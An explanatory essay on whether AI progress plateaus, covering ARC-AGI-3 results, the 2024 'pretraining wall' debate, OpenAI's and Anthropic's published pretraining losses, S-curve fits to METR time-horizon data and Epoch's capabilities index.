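ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goals. At its launch every leading model scored below 1%, and in May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Part of this plateau came from the software that connected the models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

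ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% without extra reasoning, 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. A tester who had tried only the first two settings might have reported that reasoning hurts, much as the prize entrants reported that size did. With software that preserves its reasoning, Astra's best score was 99.9%. GPT-6.2 has since reached 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the software that preserves reasoning.

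### Whether a plateau predicts a rise

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, claim that a plateau across model sizes indicates the possibility of a later rise. In their theory, a model can combine two skills if the two occur together often enough in its training data, or if a chain of such links joins them. Suppose that each of many skills has *d* links on average. The share of skills that belong to one large connected group, γ, satisfies

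γ = 1 − exp(−*d*γ)

When *d* is at most 1, the share γ is zero. It is 58% at *d* = 1.5, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3. A task that needs five of these skills succeeds with a probability of at least γ⁵, which is 7%, 32% and 74% at those three values of *d*. Larger models train on more data and form more links, so accuracy starts at zero and then climbs steeply as models grow.

Advanced skills need more links and depend on simpler skills, so models acquire them at larger sizes. If a test's questions fall into separate groups by difficulty, accuracy rises once for each group and is flat in between. In Nayak and Varshney's numerical example, 40% of the questions draw on fairly basic skills, 40% on harder ones and 20% on very advanced ones, so the curve should level off near 40% and again near 80%.

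They derived these plateaus from equations and invented settings, and did not test them on real language models. The cases above fit the theory only partly. Word in Context was flat and then rose, as the theory predicts. But in the theory, accuracy only rises with size, so it cannot explain the falls on the inverse scaling tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, the rise followed a change of recipe. The same equations give a flat curve when a model has learned every group of skills. Errors in an answer key, like ImageNet's, can also flatten a curve.

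A flat curve alone therefore does not predict whether larger models will improve. The theory suggests sorting the questions by the skills they need and checking whether the failures are concentrated in a harder group. If they are, the test has skills left to learn, though the theory does not predict whether an affordable model would learn them.

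## The claim in 2024 that language-model pretraining had hit a wall

Developers of language models rely heavily on the pretraining loss because test scores can stay at chance while a model improves, as GPT-3's arithmetic scores did. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers extrapolate loss curves to decide how large the next model should be, and they had already misread one set of curves before anyone claimed that pretraining had hit a wall.

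### Larger models or more text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts the remaining loss by about 11%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues also estimated how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a compute budget fixes the product of parameters and tokens. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute^0.73, which leaves compute^0.27 for text. By that estimate, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this approach between 2020 and early 2022, when model size rose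 from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 530 billion in Megatron-Turing NLG, with Jurassic-1 and Gopher in between. Each of the four trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a poor use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that size and text should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times the compute should buy ten times as much of each. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

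loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second is the cost of having a finite model, and the third the cost of having finite text. To test the advice they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

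| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × *N* × *D*) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss due to finite model, by the formula | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to finite text, by the formula | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss, by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla, but by the formula, the shortage of text added five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Anyone who had kept training larger models on 300 billion tokens would have reached a plateau and might easily have blamed the size of the models.

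Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. The earlier study had used one schedule for all its runs, with the rate falling gradually towards the end. Partway through such a run, the rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point. The same effect causes the noise floor in a run that never lowers its rate. Using these intermediate losses to judge shorter runs therefore underestimates how well they can do.

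Later work supported the advice but cast doubt on the explanation. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the disagreement by correcting the compute counted for the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training and the optimizer settings for each model size. They found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to the 2020 team's leaving the embedding table out of its parameter counts. The table is a large part of a small model but a negligible part of a large one, so omitting it made the best model size seem to grow faster than it did.

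The estimated floor of 1.69 was also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from the Chinchilla paper's charts, refitted the same formula and got a floor of about 1.82. A model could therefore reach a loss of 1.80 under the original fit but not under the new one.

### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg published a similar account within days and added that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Ilya Sutskever, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief scientist that year and founded a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he explained at the NeurIPS conference that computing power keeps growing, but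 there is only one internet to train on.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered on social media that "there is no wall". Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, had more evidence to draw on. In August, he and his colleagues had estimated that supplies of power, chips and data would probably allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4's training computation by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Their estimate did not establish that the resulting models would be good.

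In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor argued that it was premature either to declare the end of scaling or to trust insiders who said it would go on. They noted how fast the accepted story had changed, since industry leaders had until recently assured everyone that scaling would continue for years. They also argued that such leaders have a poor record of predicting AI and a commercial interest in what people believe.

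The claim that pretraining had "hit a wall" could mean two things. The loss might no longer have been falling as fast as the power law predicts, or it might have been falling on schedule while the models improved less than customers hoped. The second would cast doubt on the usefulness of a lower loss but not on the scaling law. Most of the press reports concerned the quality of the models, though they often mentioned scaling laws. The phrase "diminishing returns" was no clearer, because returns diminish from the start even when the loss follows the power law.

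The claim soon reached people who write about regulation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that laws on advanced AI largely assume that better models will come from larger pretraining runs, and warned that this approach "may be hitting a wall". Nobody outside the laboratories could check this, because no leading developer had published its pretraining losses.

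### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI published them two years later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a shared measure of pretraining progress that developers could use to set common safety limits. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the models did not see in training.

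*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the test text. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 15%, the negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.897, and their average is 0.90. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss turns it back into a probability, here 41%, which is the geometric mean of the three.

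KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Once OpenAI's researchers started using the recent model, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, gives more exact values for several models, along with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale.

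| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | not given |

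A rise from 40% to 47% over four years is larger than it may seem, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. A model with a loss of 0.91 gives one exact passage of 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, a probability of *e*^(−91). At a loss of 0.76, the probability is *e*^(−76), about three million times higher. This ratio doesn't measure how often a model writes working code, since there are usually many acceptable ways to write ten lines, but it does explain why a difference in the second decimal place of the loss can matter.

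OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5, so the table can also be used to check the 2024 reports. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reporters were right that Orion was a smaller improvement, but the loss still fell, so pretraining had not stopped working. However, GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months.

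OpenAI's next models did not build on that gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages of training after pretraining. Raschka took the same chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, which is correct for November 2026 but not for OpenAI's main line of models in 2024.

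### A sevenfold change of slope

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, plotted the 13 published losses by release date and fitted two straight lines to all of them except the unreleased model's. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

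At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years (0.15/0.022). At the later rate, it would have taken just under one. It actually took three years and eight months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra's in November 2026, and most of it came in the last nine months.

The slope of 0.022 overstates progress during the debate about the wall, because the first line starts with GPT-3.5 and includes the large drop to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, released about two years apart, the loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.902. Pachocki rounded the GPT-4 figure, so the difference is uncertain, but it can hardly be more than 0.013, or about 0.006 a year. Anyone at OpenAI who plotted this curve in late 2024 without Orion would have seen an almost horizontal line.

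The figure of 7.1 for the later acceleration is imprecise because it comes from two lines fitted to only twelve points in total. 机器之心 gives METR's range as about four to ten times. Even a fourfold acceleration would be a large change.

### Anthropic's losses

Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published his company's curve twelve days after Pachocki's. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, the losses were:

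| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own text, and some text is easier to predict. The difference between 0.279 and 0.904 therefore doesn't show whose model was better. The shapes of the curves can still be compared, with some care.

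Anthropic's curve has a flat stretch too. Its three Sonnet models, released over eight months around the time of the reports, all had a loss of 0.279. But the loss had fallen by 0.016 in the four months before that stretch, so Anthropic's pretraining was not stuck for all of 2024.

The curve also appears to have steepened in 2026, though a handful of models over seven months is too little evidence to be sure. From June 2024 to April 2026 the loss fell by 0.029, or about 0.016 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.7 times as fast. That comparison favors the recent period because it begins with a released model and ends with an unreleased one. If it ends with Opus 5.5 instead, the recent rate is close to the old one.

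### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that this was widely known in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, so there was time for another run. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certainly true, only that any alternative should have to improve on it.

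One detail in the published losses supports it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The first part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore brought losses back to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger, more expensive model.

Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.23, an average of just under 0.06 a year. If the catch-up account is right and the fall in 2026 came mostly from a backlog, the slope should ease towards roughly that average once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If research itself has become faster, the slope should stay near 0.156 or steepen. The unreleased model, at 0.732, was better again, but one more point from the same month is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

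### Whether the flat stretch was an artifact

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards.

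The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. Suppose that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a newer tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total of 910, but its loss per token is 0.958. A newer model with a loss of 0.904 would then have a total of 859 and would really be predicting the file more than 5% better. The 950 is invented, and OpenAI's two tokenizers may cut code into nearly equal numbers of tokens. If there is any such distortion, it hid progress in the flat stretch, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again or began correcting for them.

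OpenAI also concedes that its set of test code is small. This matters less for comparing models, because every model predicted the same text, and an unusually hard file would raise all their losses. Ord also raises the more serious objection that the text is code. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text.

The choice of code as the test text probably doesn't account for a sevenfold change of slope, judging by Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous set), all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three mixtures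 correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the choice of mixture. OpenAI's models may differ from these, so a test on OpenAI's own models and ordinary prose would be better evidence.

### Whether research became faster

A third explanation is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems. In a study published in early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

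The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that attribution. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and at the time nobody credited AI assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's increase may come from the same move to large-scale RL, made a year later.

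That argument concerns benchmark scores, which depend on all the stages of training. RL does not lower the base model's loss, so the argument does not explain the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. The same caution applies to that fall, though, because a company that takes a delayed step looks for a while as if its research has sped up.

The scores are also puzzling if the loss curve measures progress directly, because METR found no increase in OpenAI's ECI scores nearly as large as the increase in its pretraining progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible reason from a later METR note: models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Two models with different base losses could then get similar scores if the weaker one gains more from long reasoning. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a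 format that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports. If OpenAI's research had become seven times as productive, a matching jump in capabilities would be hard to miss, so faster research can be at most part of the explanation.

Catching up probably accounts for the largest part of OpenAI's acceleration. That explanation fits the long flat stretch, Brockman's remark and the level of GPT-5.5. It also explains why Anthropic, which had not stalled for as long, saw a much smaller change. Faster research may well have added to OpenAI's acceleration.

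### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's objection to loss as a safety limit also bears on the 2024 claims. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The difference came from RL, which trained o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic's three Sonnets all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Pachocki likewise says of his own measure that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

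Ivanov estimated how much models with public weights improved for reasons other than a lower loss. He fitted the ECI score as a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date, and the fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their improvement came from something other than a lower loss. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

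Anyone watching only OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, but the models were improving quickly. The scores showed that improvement but not the stall in pretraining. The public argument of November 2024 included very little data on either loss or scores.

A base model's loss can also look worse without the finished product being weaker. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan lists changes that have this effect, including a different decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining. He raises this because a developer could use it to get under a limit. But a developer might also make the same change just to save money, and the published curve would then flatten a little even though the finished model was no less able. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the same setting for the errors in Kaplan's own paper.

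### How the claims of 2024 turned out

Sutskever, who had run research at OpenAI until May 2024, was right that its main line of models had plateaued. But the plateau was not a ceiling, since two years later the company had a released model at 0.761 and another at 0.732. His explanation, that the supply of text was running out, was also wrong as a forecast of a halt, because developers found ways to lower the loss with or without another internet's worth of text.

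Marcus could fairly reply that the companies did not get there by scale alone, since they also added RL and changed the pretraining recipe. Kaplan supports part of that reply, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. That is far below the runs that Sevilla expected to become possible. If the claim had been that making GPT-4 larger and changing nothing else would disappoint, GPT-4.5 would count in its favour, because its loss improved less than half as much as in the previous step and it scored lower than a smaller model trained to reason. But the larger model did predict text better, so even that result shows poor value for money rather than a ceiling.

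Altman was right that there was no wall, but he gave no evidence at the time, and the company he ran had the flattest published curve. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's advice has held up best. The two best-informed people in the dispute contradicted each other and both had companies to promote, so outsiders who believed one over the other would have been relying on reputation.

Some of what comes next in any text is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, and no model can predict it every time. Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code therefore has a lower limit, but KIberblick notes that nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing which. If the curve flattened there, the loss could be near its limit, or another change to the training recipe could lower it further. Raschka would like to see the same chart with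 training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Outsiders could then see whether OpenAI's loss stopped responding to compute in 2023 or whether the company simply stopped adding much, but OpenAI has not published such a chart.

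## S-curves fitted to METR's time-horizon data

Until November 2026, outsiders had no loss curves from the leading laboratories, and many judged the pace of progress from a chart by METR, the group that later analysed OpenAI's losses. The chart plots the length of the software tasks a model can complete against the model's release date. In 2025 METR reported that this length was growing exponentially. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the same data. Their curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

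### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes to do them.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR's larger task set has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that checks the result. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits

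ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted for that model. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. Suppose a model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks and halve with each doubling of length. They are then 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and even at 60, so its horizon is one hour.

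A one-hour time horizon mostly means that a model can do about half of the one-hour tasks and can't do the others, rather than that it succeeds half the time on each one. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the formula fully described the model's chances of success.

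In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth. A straight line fitted the 2025 data closely (*R*² of 0.98), and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

METR's researchers had tried an S-curve too, and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed this. They took METR's horizons for the 15 models that had advanced the record, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

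*h* = γ / (1 + *e*^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))

where *h* is the horizon and *d* the release date. The ceiling is γ, and the other two numbers set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues built a second model, in which a language model's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. They proved, for a simplified version, that a product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially, then levels off after the last midpoint. On this view, progress looked exponential only because reasoning improved rapidly as base ability flattened, and progress will stop unless another advance of the same size arrives.

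Ge and colleagues compared the fits by their average squared error. The last column shows the square root of that figure, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Fit | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Errors in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
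| METR's exponential | Errors in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible splines | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The gap between 27 and 340 is less decisive than it looks because it depends on measuring errors in minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137. A curve that puts GPT-4 at 8 minutes adds 16 to the sum of squares, while one that misses GPT-5 by 10% adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, the first error counts about 50 times as much as the second. The S-curve was therefore fitted mostly to the newest few models, whereas METR's line was fitted to all 15 equally. Over 15 models, a mean of 340 makes a total of about 5,100, and a 71-minute miss on one recent model would account for all of it.

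The table also suggests that a fit scores well mainly when it is optimised for the score itself. The one fit that minimised errors in minutes came first by a wide margin, and the splines did worse than METR's straight line even though they can bend into many more shapes.

Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits optimised different things, and they note that they tested every curve on the data it was fitted to. They say they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

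### The ceiling that the curve implied

An S-curve of this kind is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, so anyone who accepts the inflection date of 6 June 2025 can work out the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates on either side of that date as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve typically misses by only five minutes, so it must have passed through roughly that range, which puts its ceiling at about 184 to 220 minutes, or between three and four hours.

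A model had already passed that ceiling when the paper came out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower bound is above the ceiling.

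Ajeya Cotra of METR had forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, partly by extending the exponential trend. By March she thought this was much too low. Extending the exponential trend, like fitting the S-curve, had therefore given too low a figure.

These later estimates are much less precise than the earlier ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the larger set contains nothing longer than about 30 hours. Cotra calls it nearly saturated, and the human times for more of its long tasks are guesses. When a model solves most of the tasks, METR has few failures with which to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's series on these tasks ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian's version of the plot shows exponential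 growth through that point, but its last points are the least reliable.

Passing one fitted ceiling does not refute S-curves in general, since a new fit would move the inflection point later. The series cannot test the second model this way, because that model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, after the series had ended. However, Cotra and Denain found OpenAI's pretraining loss falling about seven times faster from early 2026, which counts against the model's assumption that base ability has been flattening since late 2024.

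### Why the early part of an S-curve does not reveal its ceiling

The difficulty applies to any forecast of this type. Let *K* be the ceiling, *r* the initial growth rate and *t*₀ the date of the inflection point. The S-curve and the exponential that it resembles early on are

S-curve: *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

exponential: *K* *e*^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))

When the S-curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, dividing the first expression by the second gives 1 − *f*, so the S-curve is below the exponential by exactly the fraction *f*. At 5% of its ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential. The table shows a hypothetical S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours and an initial doubling time of seven months.

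| Months | S-curve | Matching exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5.3 hours | 5% |
| 7.5 | 10 hours | 11 hours | 10% |
| 16 | 20 hours | 25 hours | 20% |
| 30 | 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| 44 | 80 hours | 400 hours | 80% |

The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 56% below METR's estimate. With errors of that size, one measurement could not distinguish the two curves until after the inflection point, about two and a half years into the table. Many measurements together distinguish them better, but the analyst has to estimate the exponential's slope from the same points, and a slightly lower slope removes much of the gap between the curves. A ceiling of 1,000 hours would also change the first row by less than 5%. Ge and colleagues' fit could not have found a distant ceiling, and the ceiling it did find came from a bend in the newest few points.

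A real bend would also appear on the logarithmic plot. The percentage growth rate of an S-curve is *r*(1 − *f*), so it falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. If that point was June 2025, the doubling time should have lengthened before then. Epoch AI found the opposite, a 40% faster rise in METR's horizons from October 2024. (Khatri and colleagues' S-curve for a single RL run did forecast well, but that run had visibly bent before they extrapolated it.)

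### What a minute of human time measures

All of these fits treat a tenfold increase in horizon as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI directly from the results of 26 systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted held-out results better than the usual one, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

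They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their result matters more for the next stretch of the curve, because nobody knows how task difficulty changes with the time humans need beyond 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply there, a model could improve a great deal while its horizon barely moved, and the plateau would result from measuring ability in human time. If difficulty stays flat, a small improvement would look like a large one.

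Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, which could change the doubling time as well.

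### How Epoch links tests that saturate

An index that joins many tests can cover a wider range than one set of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model of ability *C* scores

1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where α is the steepness of that test's curve. Each test is thus an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Suppose one test has a difficulty of 1 and another a difficulty of 3, both with α = 2.

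| Ability of the model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row. Someone with only the easy test would see gains of 38, 10 and 2 points and suspect a ceiling, but the hard test starts to climb as the easy one flattens. Results from models that took both tests determine how much harder one is than the other, and a chain of such overlaps can link two tests even if no model took both.

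Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, without using any dates. The estimated ability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ability also predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (*R*² of 0.85), so a straight-line rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.

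At its upper end, the method has the same weakness as an early S-curve fit. Few models do well on the newest tests, so the data cover only the flat bottom of those tests' curves. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated how hard these tests are.

### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI found that the best scores on the public index rose 90% faster from April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this with a stricter test than Ge and colleagues had used. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to earlier models. The line for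 reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

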